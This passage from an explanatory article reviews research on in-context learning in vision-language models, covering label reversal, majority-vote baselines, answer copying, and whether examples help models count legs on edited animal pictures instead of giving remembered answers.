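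The two conditions don't separate the abilities perfectly. The prompts with abstract labels also left out wording that hinted at the task, so low scores may partly reflect the missing hints. If a large model learns from the pairs, random labels will mislead it, so its score may understate how well it recognizes the task. The balance between the two abilities can also shift during training. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that, as several text-only models were trained, their scores under the two conditions often moved in opposite directions.

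The dax and blicket task already tests models on pictures with abstract labels, as does naming film characters in TrueMICL. The new labels have to be assigned consistently, however. Chen, Han and colleagues replaced the answers in visual questions with random English words, and both models' scores fell to about zero with 16 demonstrations. No rule linked the words to the pictures, and the original answers still counted as correct, so the result shows that the models stopped giving ordinary answers but not whether they could learn new labels.

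### Reversing the labels

If the examples call every cat a dog and every dog a cat, a model that follows them will get most answers wrong when scored by the usual meanings of the words. Its score can fall well below 50%, which random guessing can't explain.

Reversal also gives a clearer signal than random labels. Suppose a model would get a share $q$ of two-label questions right from its own knowledge, and it follows the examples instead on a share $f$ of them, with equal skill. Its scores are then

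$$\text{reversed} = (1-f)q + f(1-q), \qquad \text{random} = (1-f)q + \tfrac{1}{2}f.$$

If $q$ is 90% and the model follows the examples a quarter of the time, random labels lower its score from 90% to 80%, while reversed labels lower it to 70%. Under these simplified assumptions, reversing the labels always lowers the score by twice as much as randomizing them. With only 60 queries, the larger drop could be distinguishable from noise when the smaller one is not.

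Min and colleagues also tested models with examples in which every label was wrong, which reverses the labels when there are only two. In classification, a model trained specifically on few-shot prompts kept 92% of the gain it got from correct examples. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples. These models relied mostly on what they had already learned about the tasks.

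Reversal is useless with made-up names, because swapping "dax" and "blicket" throughout the examples simply changes the right answer.

### Majority votes and copied answers

A model can also score well by reusing the answers in its prompt. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues compared IDEFICS with a voting program on image classification. They first selected demonstrations similar to the query, using a separate model called CLIP to measure the similarity $s_i$ of each one. The program then picked the label with the largest total weight:

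$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{i:\,y_i=y} e^{s_i}.$$

Suppose two demonstrations with the label "cat" have similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, and one with the label "dog" has a similarity of 0.9. The total for "cat" is 2.23 + 1.65 = 3.88 and the total for "dog" is 2.46, so the program answers "cat". Copying the closest example would give "dog". Cases like this show which of the two strategies a model's answers resemble.

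With 16 similar demonstrations, IDEFICS did about as well as the voting program on classification. Both did worse when the researchers balanced the labels in the prompt. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues conclude that the model was relying on the distribution of answers rather than really learning. The comparison counts against choosing IDEFICS as a classifier, because the voting program costs far less to run.

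An equal score is weaker evidence about how the model works. Two systems that each get 70 of 100 answers right may both be right on as few as 40 of them, so the tester should also compare individual answers. In the dax task, giving a new picture the label of the most similar example is a good solution, and a model that does this by comparing the pictures itself has learned from the examples. In the classification test, CLIP had already done much of the comparing, and deleting the pictures from the selected demonstrations made no significant difference.

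Some tasks rule out this strategy. In operator induction, the closest example to "2 ? 7" might be "2 ? 6 = 8", and copying its answer would be wrong. The tester can also leave out any example that has the same answer as the query.

Huang and colleagues found individual cases of copying in question answering, and Bertini Baldassini and colleagues measured how often it might happen. With similar demonstrations, IDEFICS gave exactly the same answer as the last demonstration in 12% of visual questions, excluding "yes" and "no" answers. For captions, the figure was 24% with four demonstrations and 4% with 32. Exact matches were extremely rare with random demonstrations. Some matches will be correct answers that the model reached independently, so matches among its wrong answers are better evidence of copying.

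### Finding the rule and applying it to the query

In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li examine whether models fail when forming a "task mapping" from the examples or when transferring it to the query. They tested four models on outlier detection, with each puzzle in both words and pictures, much as TwinICL does with its shape puzzles.

| Model | No examples, text | No examples, pictures | Four examples, text | Four examples, pictures |
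|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 45.2 | 88.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 43.6 | 80.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 49.4 | 44.6 | 91.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 50.0 | 48.0 | 89.7 | 78.8 |

Without examples, the models did about equally well with text and pictures. But they didn't know whether to name the odd color or the odd shape, so even a model with perfect vision would get only about half right. Scores of 44% to 48% are close to that limit, which suggests that the models could usually read a single picture. With examples, they did worse on pictures than on text by 4 to 25 points. (A second table in the paper gives the smallest model 69.1% on pictures with four examples, not 63.6%, which would reduce the largest gap to 19 points.)

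With pictures, the models more often named a shape when the examples called for a color, or the reverse. They also more often chose the right attribute but named the wrong object. The first error could come from failing to find the rule or from finding it and failing to apply it, since both lead to the same answer.

To separate the steps, Wang and Li examined attention, which measures how much each part of the prompt draws on the others. In the middle layers, the answers in the examples drew strongly on the correct objects in their pictures, even when the model got the query wrong. The end of the query drew on the examples only in later layers, where the link between answers and objects was less clear. Wang and Li conclude that models can form the mapping but don't reliably transfer it.

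They then forced the models to spread their attention evenly over the pictures. Three models fell to between 45% and 52%, about what they would score if they could still read the query but could no longer identify which attribute to name. Gemma 3-27B fell to zero, so the change must have damaged something more basic in that model. Attention to the right parts of the pictures therefore matters, but these results don't show which of the two steps failed.

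Strengthening the link between the query and the examples tests the explanation more directly. Wang and Li made the query's attention to the example images resemble the pattern in the middle layers. On outlier detection, three models gained about one point each and the fourth didn't improve. If poor transfer causes most of the gap, this method repairs very little of it. A control prompt that states the rule, such as "name the odd color", would show how many of the remaining errors have another cause.

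## What examples add when the question already states the task

Vision-language models often answer "two" when asked how many legs a peacock has in a picture that shows it with three. The question already states the task, with no hidden rule to infer or made-up word to learn, so a model that can count to three should get it right. Yet some models do much better after seeing pictures of other animals, each labeled with the number of legs shown.

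*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, an October 2026 study from Princeton University, opens with the example of counting a peacock's legs. The prior answer, which training makes likely whatever the image shows, is "two". A picture edited to show a different number of legs can reveal whether a model counted them or remembered how many a peacock has, whereas both lead to "two" with an ordinary photograph.

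### Remembering instead of counting

The leg-counting task comes from Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They added a fifth leg to pictures of 68 mammals and a third leg to pictures of 23 birds. Five leading models of the time averaged 2% accuracy on these pictures, and about 94% of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs.

Newer models do better but still have the problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures, with four possible answers to each question. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones, and Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. The prior answer accounted for 77% of the errors on edited pictures.

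A model may fail in this way even though its visual encoder has encoded the extra leg. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. It could tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones 95% of the time, while the full model nearly always answered "four". But the classifier had learned from about 5,600 labeled pictures, so its success shows that the encoder's output contained the information, not that the full model could use it. The full model was right only 66% of the time when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five.

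### Ordinary and edited images

The Princeton study has five tasks. The pictures below illustrate the two kinds of image:

| Task | Ordinary image | Edited image |
|---|---|---|
| Count an animal's legs | A peacock with two legs | A peacock with three |
| Name an animal's color | A black raven | A pink raven |
| Name a traffic sign's shape | An octagonal stop sign | A diamond-shaped stop sign |
| Say which way an object faces | Front, back, left or right | Up or down |
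| Say where one object is relative to another | A common arrangement | An unusual one |

The Princeton researchers used Google's Gemini to produce both kinds of image, so the edited ones wouldn't stand out as model-made. Two people labeled each picture without knowing the intended answer. The researchers kept a picture only if both people gave that answer and found no flaws, which left 510 of the 936 edited candidates. They also made versions of the tasks with plain shapes, for which prior knowledge doesn't suggest an answer.

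The tests used prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations, with ten different sets of demonstrations at each number above zero. The sets contained the possible answers in nearly equal numbers, so a model couldn't gain by learning that one answer was more common. Where possible, they also contained equal numbers of ordinary and edited images.

### Where the gains fall

The edited and ordinary images come with the same question and the same answer format, so if the examples taught only the format, accuracy should rise about equally on both. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from 0 to 16 examples for three sizes of Qwen3-VL, with edited images first and ordinary ones second.

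| Task | 4B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | +11.0 / −5.7 | +32.6 / −7.0 | +29.4 / −6.3 |
| Color | +0.3 / +6.2 | +15.3 / −3.8 | +18.9 / +2.3 |
| Shape | +2.3 / +8.8 | +12.3 / 0 | +15.6 / +0.2 |
| Direction | +8.5 / +6.6 | +21.0 / −0.5 | +39.8 / +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +1.2 / −0.9 | +5.2 / −0.2 | +12.3 / +2.9 |
| Published overall figure | not given | +15.1 / −1.6 | +27.2 / +2.9 |

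In the two larger models, nearly all of the gain is on edited images. This is strong evidence that the examples did more than teach the format, which was their main effect on ordinary question-answering benchmarks.

With 16 examples, the 32B model's error rate on edited images fell from 39% to 24%. On ordinary images, it was 13% without examples and slightly higher with 16. Ordinary images left less room for improvement, but that doesn't explain the difference, since the error rate there didn't fall at all.

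The pattern is much weaker in small models. On color and shape, the 4B model improved more on ordinary images than on edited ones, and the 8B model got 11.5 points worse at naming the direction of edited objects. Some of the small models' gains may come from learning the answer format. The scoring program accepts an answer only inside curly brackets, and the question about traffic signs lists the options in brackets without asking the model to put its answer in brackets.

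The direction task is weaker evidence than its large gains suggest. All the edited images show objects facing up or down, and none of the ordinary ones do. The examples may therefore have made the model more likely to answer "up" or "down", regardless of the object. The spatial task may have the same problem, since none of the original images showed one object on top of or below another.

The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The paper lists 90 ordinary and 110 edited images for counting, but the separate gains match the overall gain only if about 60 of the 200 were ordinary. That split would also explain why seven of the ten models in a wider comparison scored exactly 30.0% without examples, which is the score they would get by always giving the animal's usual number of legs. If we weight the 235B model's five gains on edited images by the listed counts, they average 22.6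 points, not 27.2. These discrepancies make the size of the effect uncertain, but the larger models gained more on edited images in every task.

Models of about 30 billion parameters from five families all improved with 16 examples, by between 9.7 and 30.3 points over both kinds of image. Qwen3.5-27B gained the most, but its gain is probably the least informative. Without examples, it scored 15% at saying which way a simple shape was pointing, slightly worse than guessing among the six options, while the 4B version scored 72.5%. With 16 examples, the 27B model scored 99.9%, so it could evidently see the shapes and had probably misunderstood the question or used the wrong format when it had no examples.

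### Blocking the parts that suggest the animal

The Princeton researchers also looked inside the models for the source of the errors. They used two methods that translate the vectors for small patches of an image into words. In the peacock picture, some patches translate to "peacock" and others to "legs". With 16 examples, the models attended less to the "peacock" patches and more to the "legs" patches while answering.

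A change in attention doesn't show what caused the errors, so they also blocked the models from using the "peacock" patches while answering. For comparison, they blocked the same number of patches at random. These are the scores on leg counting, over ordinary and edited images together:

| Condition | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemma 4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 32.1 | 40.9 |
| No examples, random patches blocked | 28.2 | 36.5 |
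| No examples, animal patches blocked | 46.3 | 58.8 |
| 16 examples | 54.4 | 73.9 |

Without examples, blocking the animal patches helped a great deal, so recognizing the animal must cause some of the errors. When the researchers gave Qwen3-VL 16 examples but blocked the leg patches, its score fell to 24.3%, which suggests it had been using the legs in the picture.

Alzahrani and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on edited pictures rose by 4.3 points. Replacing "parrot" with "this animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the prior answer seems to come from the picture rather than from the animal's name.

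Examples and blocking both raise accuracy and reduce the influence of the animal patches. This doesn't prove that they work in the same way, because the examples may do other things too.

### Whether a warning would do as much

The examples might help just by showing the model that the pictures are strange. Because the answers are balanced across five possible leg counts, at least three of the 16 examples show each count. At least nine of the 16 animals therefore have one, three or five legs, which no bird or mammal normally has.

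The question may also be ambiguous. The Princeton paper says the model is asked how many legs are visible, but the actual prompt is "How many legs does this animal have?" A model could treat this as a question about peacocks in general, in which case the examples would show that the answer should come from the picture.

A sentence such as "count only what is visible" would address both concerns. The Princeton researchers didn't test one, and they didn't test examples made up entirely of unedited animals. They did try other kinds of example on leg counting with Qwen3-VL-32B:

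| What the 16 examples showed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 32.1 |
| Animals and their number of legs | 54.4 |
| Plain shapes and their number | 43.5 |
| Animals and their colors | 34.6 |
| Traffic signs and their shapes | 25.2 |

Examples with plain shapes produced about half of the full gain, although they contain no strange animals. They may have shown the model that it should count what is in the picture. Examples with unusually colored animals added only 2.5 points, so a general hint that the pictures are odd doesn't seem to be enough. However, an unusual color, such as a pink raven's, gives little warning about legs. The other half of the gain could come from a more specific warning, or from seeing what counts as a leg.

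In another test, the researchers put a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question. This lowered the score without examples from 33.0% to 28.9%, but 16 examples still raised it to 51.0%. Examples can therefore help even when the prompt includes a sentence that favors the prior answer. This result doesn't show what a sentence favoring the picture would do.

Two other studies tested sentences of that kind. Alzahrani and colleagues told their 16 models that some pictures were altered and added, "Count only what you actually see." Average accuracy on edited pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. Vo and colleagues told five models to answer only from what was visible, and their average over seven tasks rose from 17.1% to 18.9%. Examples produced much larger gains in the Princeton study, which suggests that a warning wouldn't work as well. But the pictures, the models and most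 of the tasks were different, so the difference between the gains doesn't measure what the examples add.

(People scored 97.5% on the edited pictures in CounterCount without the warning and 97.8% with it. But they had all passed a qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures were edited, so they already knew to expect strange animals.)

A more specific warning had a much larger effect. Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two examples, a four-legged animal and a five-legged one, and its leg-counting score rose from 9.5% to 25.3%. The score rose to 60.8% when they also described the labels as verified and added the hint "This is an animal with an unusual number of legs". Describing the labels as verified had not helped by itself, so the hint must account for most of the further increase.

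But this hint gives away part of the answer, that the usual number is wrong for this picture. All the edited mammals had five legs, so a model that always answered "five" would get 68 of the 91 animals right (75%) without counting. With the same prompt, the accuracy of o4-mini, an older reasoning model, rose from 0.2% to only 8.3%. It gave the usual number in 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but most of its replies were now some other wrong number. So discouraging the usual answer is not enough to make a model count correctly.

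A tester could settle this by running the same edited pictures with four prompts: the question alone, the question with a warning that applies to the whole test, the question with unedited examples, and the question with the usual mixture of edited and unedited examples. If the warning worked as well as the mixture, the examples would be unnecessary for this purpose, much as a stated rule can make them unnecessary on a hidden-rule task. If the unedited examples also worked well, even the warning would be unnecessary, and a reminder to look at the picture would probably be enough. The unedited set could include insects and spiders so that the answers weren't all two or four.

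### Calling up an ability and teaching one

The Princeton researchers explain their results with a version of the Bayesian account in which the examples change how likely the model is to use each of several procedures. A simplified version with two procedures makes this easier to check. Suppose that a model counts the legs on a share $q$ of the pictures and gives the animal's usual number on the rest. Let $c$ be its accuracy when it counts. The usual number is always right on ordinary pictures and always wrong on edited ones, so

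$$\text{edited accuracy} = qc, \qquad \text{ordinary accuracy} = qc + (1-q).$$

If examples raise $q$ by $\Delta$ and leave $c$ unchanged, accuracy rises by $c\Delta$ on edited pictures and falls by $(1-c)\Delta$ on ordinary ones. This would explain why the larger models got slightly worse at counting the legs of normal animals: they replaced a reliable memory with imperfect counting. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the changes of +32.6 and −7.0 imply that it counted on about 40 percentage points more of the pictures, with an accuracy of 82%. The 235B model's changes also imply an accuracy of 82%. (These are rough calculations from the published gains, and they assume that legs are equally easy to count in both kinds of picture.)

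In this model, examples prompt the use of an ability without improving it. If they improved it, they would raise $c$. To look for such an effect, the Princeton researchers had models count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, which models find hard even though prior knowledge doesn't suggest an answer. Examples didn't help consistently, and for some numbers, including 10 and 15, accuracy fell below the zero-shot level. With only 50 pictures per number, any single rise or fall could be chance. On edited animals, examples also helped less for four and five legs than for lower numbers. These results suggest that a few examples did little to improve counting itself, though other examples or another task might give a different result.

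Without examples, Qwen3-VL-32B counted up to eight circles correctly 94% of the time but scored only 33% on animal legs. With 16 examples, its score on legs rose to 54%. Because the model could already count circles, neither the low score on legs nor the improvement shows that it was unable to count small numbers before it saw examples. The zero-shot failure still matters to someone who needs a model to inspect unusual objects, because it shows how the model performs without examples.

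A model that still fails after seeing examples may nevertheless have the ability being tested. The Princeton researchers argue that if a model still can't count the legs, it probably lacks the visual ability. But InternVL3.5-38B counted circles with 89% accuracy when it had 16 examples, while its score on animal legs rose only from 30.0% to 30.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 83% on circles and 31% on legs. Legs may be harder to see than circles, or the examples may not have been enough to stop the models from answering from prior knowledge. Testing the models on edited pictures with the animal patches blocked would help distinguish these explanations.
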